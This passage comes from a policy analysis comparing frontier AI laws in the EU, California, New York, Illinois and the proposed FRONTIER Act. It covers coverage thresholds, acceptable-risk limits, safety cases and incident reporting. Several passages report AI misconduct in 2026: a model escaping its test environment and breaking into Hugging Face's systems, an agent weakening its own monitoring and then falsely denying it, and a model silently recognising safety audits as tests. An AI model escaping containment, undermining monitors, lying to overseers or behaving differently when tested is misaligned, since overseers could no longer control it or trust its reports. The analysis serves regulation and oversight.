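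The EU's combination avoids much of this. A provider can tell from the amount of computation it uses whether it will probably be covered, and the capability test handles the exceptions. Small developers still face some uncertainty because they cannot rule out being designated.

### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.) Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with finance, where regulators supervise whole banks because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs individually, by contrast, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after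 it leaves the factory.

Some risks at a frontier developer have little to do with any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a rival build powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if a highly capable agent could use a weaker model with restricted biological data. A rule about individual models can easily miss these cases. A rule could instead cover companies based on their spending, which changes more slowly than the technology and can be checked by accountants.

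Companies might try to evade a spending test by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that this would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that the test covers too little. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law that applies only to big spenders will not reach the people building them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that applied to expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

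Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough in such a world, but argue that the leading companies would still need special attention. That is a reasonable defence of entity-based rules as one part of a regime. The best available design is probably a spending test for the main duties, plus a power, like the Commission's, to designate cheaper models that turn out to be dangerous.

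### One developer under three sets of rules

S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use computation to decide who is covered and money to decide how strictly to regulate them. Suppose a hypothetical company, Northfield, trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Its revenue was $300 million last year and $400 million over the past three years, during which it spent $2 billion on developing AI.

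| Rules | Where the lines are | Northfield's position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations; designation possible below that | Top tier |
| California's S.B. 53 | Frontier developer above 10^26 operations; "large" if revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | Lower of two tiers |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developer above 10^26 operations; "large" with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; "very large" with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Middle of three tiers |

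The amounts in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) cover the preceding 36 months, so a company could reach the $1 billion mark by spending about $333 million a year. Both the act and S.B. 53 count the revenue of affiliated companies. S.B. 53 also places lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, so Northfield would have those duties. CSIS omits them when it describes the statute as covering only developers with the required revenue.

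The American tests have gaps. If Northfield had used only 9 × 10^25 operations in total, it would fall outside both American tests, however much it spent, but would remain in the EU's top tier. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money but had no product to sell would be in the lowest tier, alongside much smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which has no revenue test, would fully cover that laboratory.

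The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds, but not lower them, after a review at least every two years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Raising the thresholds would keep the law from spreading to hundreds of ordinary models, but if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. California's legislature acknowledged the same possibility in S.B. 53 and noted that it might need to legislate again.

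### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from any of the three sets of rules if it is above that set's main threshold. The EU excuses many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. S.B. 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment.

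The American rules could miss open-weight models a few months behind the leaders, because their developers can learn from what the leaders did and may need less computation to get the same result. If a follower matched Northfield's model with half the computation, it would use 6 × 10^25 operations and escape the American rules, although its model would be just as capable and impossible to recall once released. The EU's rules would still cover it.

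Once the weights are public, other people can change them. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This exempts ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own needs, but also anyone who removes its safeguards, which takes far less computation. S.B. 53 has a similar effect, since a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

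Extending the law to everyone who holds a copy of a powerful model would be drastic. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that strict limits on using and possessing such models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close international cooperation. They would rather invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend.

It is easier to write rules that cover foreign developers than to get reliable figures on computation and spending from a company with no local office. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a developer also remains responsible when its model ends up in another company's European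 product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. The FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and S.B. 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention nationality.

### Models that never leave the company

The EU's rules cover more models than the American rules do, but are weaker on models that a company uses only internally. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

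In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, argues that because the model was still in internal testing, it is unclear whether the Act's duties on testing, security and incident reporting applied. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, can still request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

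In both American texts, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. S.B. 53 requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty and extend outside assessments of the very largest developers to the models they use internally. But the public report on each new model is due only when the developer deploys it to others, so a company that kept its most capable model to itself would have to tell the authorities about the risks without having to publish that report.

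## How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide?

A law that covers a frontier developer still has to set how safe a model must be. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. "Very small" could mean one chance in a hundred a year or one in a million. Until someone chooses an acceptable level of risk, or a workable substitute, a regulator cannot tell whether a model is too dangerous.

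At present, developers usually decide how much risk is acceptable. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could be catastrophic, but does not set any. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how providers can comply with the AI Act, also lets them write their own criteria for accepting a risk. The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would have developers identify their own thresholds too. One reason is that the state bills that passed mirrored industry practice, as CSIS found, and each company was already writing its own framework. Another reason is probably political, since an official who sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 is publicly accepting some chance of mass death.

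This arrangement is weak because the company choosing the limit also profits from the release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they estimated was acceptable. Setting the limit in advance makes this harder, and the three researchers consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked Congress to let the government, instead of AI companies, set binding safety standards.

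### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and biology

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the rate in test flights. Engineers instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts and the number of parts that would have to fail together.

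British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public, according to Koessler and colleagues. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between such limits, operators in many industries must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call this principle vague and say it encourages excessive caution.

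American nuclear regulators also have a benchmark for the reactor itself: no more than one accident with core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. If the world's roughly 440 power reactors all only just met it, such an accident would happen about every 23 years. The actual record since 1979, which includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, is somewhat worse. These accidents were terrible, but they let engineers check their calculations.

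Biological laboratories set precautions by category instead of by probability. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, requires sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

AI regulators could follow these examples in using limits set in advance, stronger protection for greater hazards, and a duty to keep reducing risk where this is cheap. They have no comparable statistics, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The aviation calculation also depends on parts failing more or less independently, whereas all copies of a model share the same flaws and attackers look for them. Even the biosafety comparison is loose, because a pathogen's properties are fairly stable, while a model can gain abilities from further training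 or new tools after experts have classified it.

### A numerical threshold, worked through

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Regulators often set several for fatal accidents, allowing a lower probability for a larger number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A regulator can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, and so avoid requiring far more protection against one than the other. Developers can choose their own safeguards as long as the risk stays below the limit, though someone has to estimate that risk.

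Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more. Northfield, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, wants to release a model that knows a lot of biology. Its staff estimate three quantities. For each, they give a low and a high figure and are 90% confident that the true value lies between them. All the numbers are invented.

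| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year to use the model in an attack | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Added chance, with the model's help, that an attempt kills 1,000 people | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The central estimate is the product of the three:

2 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000 per year

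This is less than half the limit, so Northfield would release the model if the rule looked only at the central estimate.

With the uncertainty included, the 90% range for the product runs from about 1 in 1.35 million to 1 in 460. This assumes that the three errors are independent and that each quantity is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low (each follows a log-normal distribution). There is a 35% chance that the true risk is over the limit. The average across all the possibilities is about 1 in 1,300, more than seven times the limit, because a few very bad possibilities outweigh many mild ones. A rule based on the average, or on the upper end of the range, would require Northfield to hold the model back.

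The same evidence therefore supports both decisions, and the outcome depends on which part of the range the law requires the regulator to use. Even if Northfield tested its safeguards so thoroughly that it knew they failed exactly 2% of the time, the upper end of the range would fall only to about 1 in 960, still ten times the limit, because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed. To bring the upper end of the original range under the limit without further evidence, Northfield would have to cut the central risk about 22-fold.

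A limit on each model also does not cap the total risk from all models. If 30 models each just met this limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.3% a year, or 3% over a decade. A regulator who wanted to cap the total would have to tighten the limit as the number of models grew.

### If the model can do this, it needs that protection

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because they do not think risk estimates are reliable enough to decide releases by themselves. A capability threshold is an "if-then" rule, much like a biosafety level. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the developer must protect the weights from theft and block requests for such guidance before release.

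To convert one kind of threshold into the other, a regulator needs a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm. Northfield's three-part calculation is a simple risk model, and a regulator can work backwards through it. With two attempts a year and no safeguards, the risk reaches 1 in 10,000 when an AI model adds 0.005 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success. Any model above that level would need safeguards. If the safeguards fail 2% of the time, the limit rises to 0.25 percentage points, and a model that adds more than that would need better safeguards. The regulator would then have to find a laboratory or written test whose results correspond roughly to those figures, which is the hardest step.

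The main attraction of capability thresholds is that a developer can at least test for an ability before release, whereas it cannot observe how many terrorists will use the model. The drawback is that a capability is only a proxy for danger. Companies have tended to ask whether an ability could possibly cause large-scale harm, not how likely that is. Koessler and colleagues think this can make the thresholds too strict, because other factors, such as attackers' lack of access to the model, may prevent the harm. A company may also unknowingly set the limits for two abilities at very different levels of risk. A threshold that is too lax seems just as possible where the company sets it and loses money by holding a model back.

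### Making the developer argue its case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators. The operator must identify what could go wrong on its own installation and show that it controls those risks, not just that it follows a list of rules.

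Northfield's main claim might be that releasing the model through its website keeps the added risk of a mass-casualty attack below the legal limit. The company would break this into smaller claims that outsiders can examine. It might argue that the model cannot give an attacker meaningful help. If the model can, Northfield has to argue that its filters stop nearly all harmful requests, that staff would notice a persistent attacker, and that nobody could steal the weights and run the model without the filters. Each claim needs evidence, such as trials with novices or attempts by hired testers to get past the filters. The reviewer looks for missing evidence and for dangers the company has not considered.

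Developers find it harder to show that a model is safe as models improve. A weak model is safe because it cannot do much harm, and tests can show this fairly directly. The developer of a stronger model has to rely on safeguards. If the model might be able to defeat them, the developer has to show that it would not try, and nobody has a dependable test for that.

Safety cases matter most when the evidence is inconclusive, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Northfield's range extends both above and below the limit, so the company could not release its model until it had better safeguards or better evidence. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a milder duty that senators considered in September, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A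 company could meet that duty by taking such steps, even if the remaining risk was high.

Companies with large legal and technical staffs will be good at writing persuasive safety cases. These protect the public only if someone competent and independent checks them.

### Two legal answers

The FRONTIER Act's July text sets a general test for acceptable risk rather than a numerical limit. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Rep. Trahan's office says outside bodies would use this test as their benchmark when assessing the very largest developers.

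The test sensibly weighs a model's benefits against its risks. A model that speeds up the search for new drugs may save many more lives than it endangers, but a fixed limit on risk doesn't count the lives saved. The test would also reject a model that is slightly dangerous and almost useless, which a fixed limit would allow.

But the definition is very permissive if an assessor just compares expected values in money. Suppose Northfield's model brings $1 billion a year in benefits and the assessor counts each death as a loss of $10 million. An attack that killed 1,000 people would then be a loss of $10 billion. At the average estimate of 1 in 1,300, the expected loss is about $7.7 million a year, so the model passes easily, as it would at any risk below 1 in 10. This reading allows more danger from more useful models, even if the benefits go mostly to customers and investors while everyone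 bears the danger. Once the benefits exceeded the expected loss, the developer would not have to add a cheap safeguard, as it would under ALARP. An assessor could give mass deaths more weight, but the definition does not require it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, would have the government set the standard for acceptable risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.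 According to the proposal, without a common scale regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts face more uncertainty about who is liable.

In effect, the proposal has officials instead of companies set capability thresholds. It answers who should decide much better than how much risk is acceptable, because it leaves the levels to the agencies. Northfield could not tell from the proposal which level its model would be on or what it would have to do. The agencies would also have to decide how many deaths are tolerable, which legislators have so far avoided doing, and they have less democratic authority to do it.

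Congress now has versions of both approaches before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act that has no binding federal safety standards and a draft SAFE AI Act that would require models to meet standards set by the government. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The two ideas would work better together. As in British nuclear regulation, the law could set a ceiling on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Below that ceiling, benefits would still count, but developers would have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so became excessive.

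### False precision, recognisable tests and frozen standards

Northfield's figures look scientific, but its staff partly guessed them. Critics can fairly object that a legal threshold would give such guesses more authority than they deserve. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements of one proposed federal scheme relied on methods that do not exist yet, including ways to evaluate severe risks and metrics for loss of control. It expected these methods to take several years to develop, so a six-month deadline for a hazard scale looks optimistic. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

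Koessler and colleagues accept most of this, and want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down, and outsiders can criticise a written estimate, including its error bars, much more easily than an unstated one.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem, because capability thresholds and most safety cases depend on test results. *AI Safety Briefing*, an online digest, reports that Mythos Preview recognised 29% of safety audits as tests without mentioning it, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model. The figure is second-hand, but it fits the wider trend that the *International AI Safety Report* described.

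Researchers can partly address this problem. The finding about Mythos Preview came from analysis of the model's internal workings, so researchers can sometimes detect recognition that a model doesn't state. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, or train a copy of the model to show its full ability. None of these methods is reliable enough to restore full confidence in a good result. Under a safety case, though, the developer would have to explain why its results did not depend on the model recognising the test, and a regulator could refuse to count the results if the developer had no convincing explanation.

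Government standards could also lock in bad practice. Officials would probably start from what the leading companies already do, and a company that met the official standard would have little legal reason to do better. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes that the government develop binding standards in repeated cycles, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks and revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

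Regular reviews help only if the officials conducting them have the staff and independence to make changes. A legislature can make their job easier by leaving tests and required safeguards, which quickly become outdated, to regulations. The limit on how many deaths to risk, and how often, could stay in the statute for years because it depends on what the public will tolerate rather than on how the latest model works.

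## What do the laws already in force require, and what have they changed?

The main frontier AI laws, in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, make developers assess severe risks, write down how they manage them and tell an authority when something goes badly wrong. None of them sets a limit on how many deaths a developer may risk. California's and the EU's laws already apply, but no company has yet had to comply with those in New York and Illinois, which start on 1 January 2027.

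### Three state laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). CSIS incorrectly gives the starting date as January 2027. After vetoing the stricter S.B. 1047 in 2024, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis described S.B. 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

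Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained that it placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original article, so summaries written before then describe the repealed text.

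Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the other two laws because large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. That duty begins in 2028.

The final texts compare as follows, with the EU's rules alongside.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
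|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | Under the Code; a summary can suffice |
| Risk assessment | Against the company's own thresholds | Same as California | Same as California | A duty under the Act |
| Security | Company describes its practices | Same as California | Same as California | A duty under the Act |
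| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No audit of the company; the Code calls for outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the act | For safety staff, plus wider cover in general state law | Through a separate EU directive |

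The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, sets a 72-hour deadline, though CSIS lists the usual deadline in Illinois as 15 days.

Lawyers disagree about whether the states have created one standard or several. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because anyone with a frontier model will operate in those states. The laws' wording favours the second view, since all three define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk almost identically. A company that follows the strictest rule on each point will satisfy nearly everything except the separate paperwork. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups the three laws around transparency,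 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the states coordinated intentionally, with Illinois adding the audit the other two lacked, and that their laws together bring American rules closer to the EU's. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model and thinks the rules became similar because the same few companies, academics and campaigners were involved in all of them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, co-wrote the California Report and was vice-chair of a group drafting the EU's Code.

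### What a large developer has to do

If revenue at Northfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, grew to $600 million a year, the company would count as a large frontier developer in all three states.

Northfield would first have to publish a safety framework. AGORA's copy of S.B. 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds at which Northfield considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company has to describe its "approach" to each topic. New York's version is slightly more demanding because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

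When Northfield released a new model, it would have to publish a report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it explained the redactions where possible and kept the full version for five years. It would also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state, while in New York the office that administers the act must agree to the change.

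Northfield must then follow its own framework. If it doesn't, or if it makes misleading statements about its compliance, the attorney general can seek a penalty in court. This enforceability is the main legal difference from the promises companies made in Seoul.

Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish the basic facts about a new model, as Northfield would at its original revenue of $300 million. But the penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large developers, so Northfield could ignore these duties without risking that penalty. Legislators may have wanted to spare start-ups, but it is odd to exempt them from a penalty for failing to report an emergency.

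The New York and Illinois laws also forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts but not the model's safety.

### Which incidents count

The reporting duty is much narrower than its deadlines suggest. All three states recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

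- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

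Under this definition, if a foreign spy stole the weights of Northfield's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. A break-in by an AI agent that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion would count only if it fitted the fourth category. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would therefore probably fall outside the definition, so the reporting deadline would not apply.

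Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*) reported that S.B. 53 did not cover an OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake.

The fourth category is the most relevant to the incidents of 2026 and the hardest to apply. An OpenAI agent weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it, which looked like deception aimed at monitoring. But whether this demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI is the first to judge. A company that believed the cause was harmless over-persistence, as OpenAI thought possible, could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

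Outsiders cannot check decisions about incidents reported under California's S.B. 53, because the law exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the reports, with the companies' names removed. New York's first summary is due from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Until California's summary appears, the public has no official count of the incidents companies reported in the law's first year.

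One reason to keep incident reports secret is that they may describe weaknesses others could exploit. A narrow definition of an incident could also help a small state office, which might miss the serious incidents if it were notified of every odd thing an agent did. But a duty to report stolen weights would produce few reports, and the state would learn about a model that its developer no longer controls.

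The states also count their reporting deadlines from different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

### Who is protected for speaking up

Employees are one of the few ways an authority can learn about an incident that a company did not report. S.B. 53 gives some of them strong protection. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

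However, these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A programmer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that the company broke S.B. 53. But S.B. 53 forbids so little that a company could do something very dangerous without breaking it.

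Illinois has closed most of this gap. Its act covers the same narrow category of employees, but the state's general Whistleblower Act protects anyone who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. An early version did, and CSIS calls its removal a missed opportunity because such protections are inexpensive and widely considered effective.

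### Europe's four duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Like providers of less powerful general-purpose models, the company must also keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The first four duties are broadly worded, and CSIS notes that the Act gives no details about how to comply. A provider reading only the statute would not know, for example, what counts as an adequate evaluation.

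The Code of Practice supplies the details. It is voluntary, but *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the Act recognises it as a way for a company to show that it is complying. The Code makes each duty more specific:

- Evaluation: the provider must bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find suitable experts.
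- Risk assessment: the provider must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Incident reporting: the provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.
- Cybersecurity: the provider must protect the model and its weights against theft and unauthorised access.

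The requirement for outside evaluators was the most disputed part. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text keeps the requirement but leaves the provider considerable room to argue that an exception applies. An evaluator under the Code tests a model for dangerous abilities, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the statute and its own framework, and so could approve a company whose model is dangerous.

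Most leading American developers signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, it still has the same four duties, but it must find its own way to show that it meets them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the signatures to the Code among the existing building blocks for an American law.

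The EU counts more kinds of incident than the American states do. The theft of a model's weights could fall under the five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches even if nobody was hurt. But LawAI notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, meaning finished products, while the reporting duty falls on providers of models. LawAI argues that a literal reading would defeat the duty's purpose and that EU courts consider a provision's aims and context as well as its wording. The Code also supports the wider reading. That interpretation is sensible, but a company that wanted to keep an incident quiet would have a legal argument for doing so until a court ruled against it.

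The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and seek fines. It sent requests for information that August, which do not mean that any provider has broken the rules. The requests can still give the AI Office useful evidence, and S.B. 53 gives California officials no express power to demand the same.

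The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify its digital laws, mostly concerned other parts of the AI Act. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, which had been due to start in August 2026. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above the government's computation threshold of 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must also report these measures to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The duties resemble the EU's, but the threshold is the same as the American one, so they apply to few models.

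China's rules are stricter at the point of release, but they focus largely on content, including political content. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. China has shown that a state can check AI services before the public gets them, but its experience provides little evidence about whether officials could judge the risk of a biological attack or a loss of control.

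### What has changed in practice

The American laws have probably had little effect on whether the leading companies have safety frameworks. They were modelled on industry practice, so they were unlikely to change it much. According to the statute, major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and its only criticism is that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. CSIS cites Oxford research that found a great deal of alignment between the companies' frameworks and the EU's Code.

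S.B. 53 should have a greater effect on whether companies keep their commitments, because their record before the laws applied left room for improvement. CSIS cites two assessments from that period. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. These results depend on the assessors' own criteria, but they provide a baseline. If S.B. 53 works, repeating the assessments should produce better results, particularly for companies that published a framework and then neglected it.

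The clearest effect so far has been on other legislatures. New York rewrote its law within months to match California's, and Illinois copied most of the text and added audits. This has simplified compliance for companies but also spread the flaws. Three states' definitions of an incident now leave out stolen weights.

Legislators cut some of the most useful provisions. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The RAISE Act began with a similar requirement, which was removed after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

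### A duty to keep promises, with no minimum promise

The state laws share a large weakness because they require a company to follow its safety framework without setting a standard for how good the framework has to be.

Suppose Northfield is choosing between two versions. The first commits it to hold back any model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a key step in making a pathogen, until testers have failed to break its safeguards for 30 days. In the second, senior staff will "consider appropriate safeguards" if a model shows concerning abilities. Each describes an approach, so each could satisfy S.B. 53. But if Northfield releases such a model after 20 days of testing, it has broken the first version and may have to pay a penalty. Proving that it had broken the second would be very hard. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend the weaker text.

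New York's requirement for detail reduces this problem. The office that runs the RAISE Act, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the act and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. The act gives the office fairly clear power to ask for more information, but much less clearly allows it to set a minimum level of safety.

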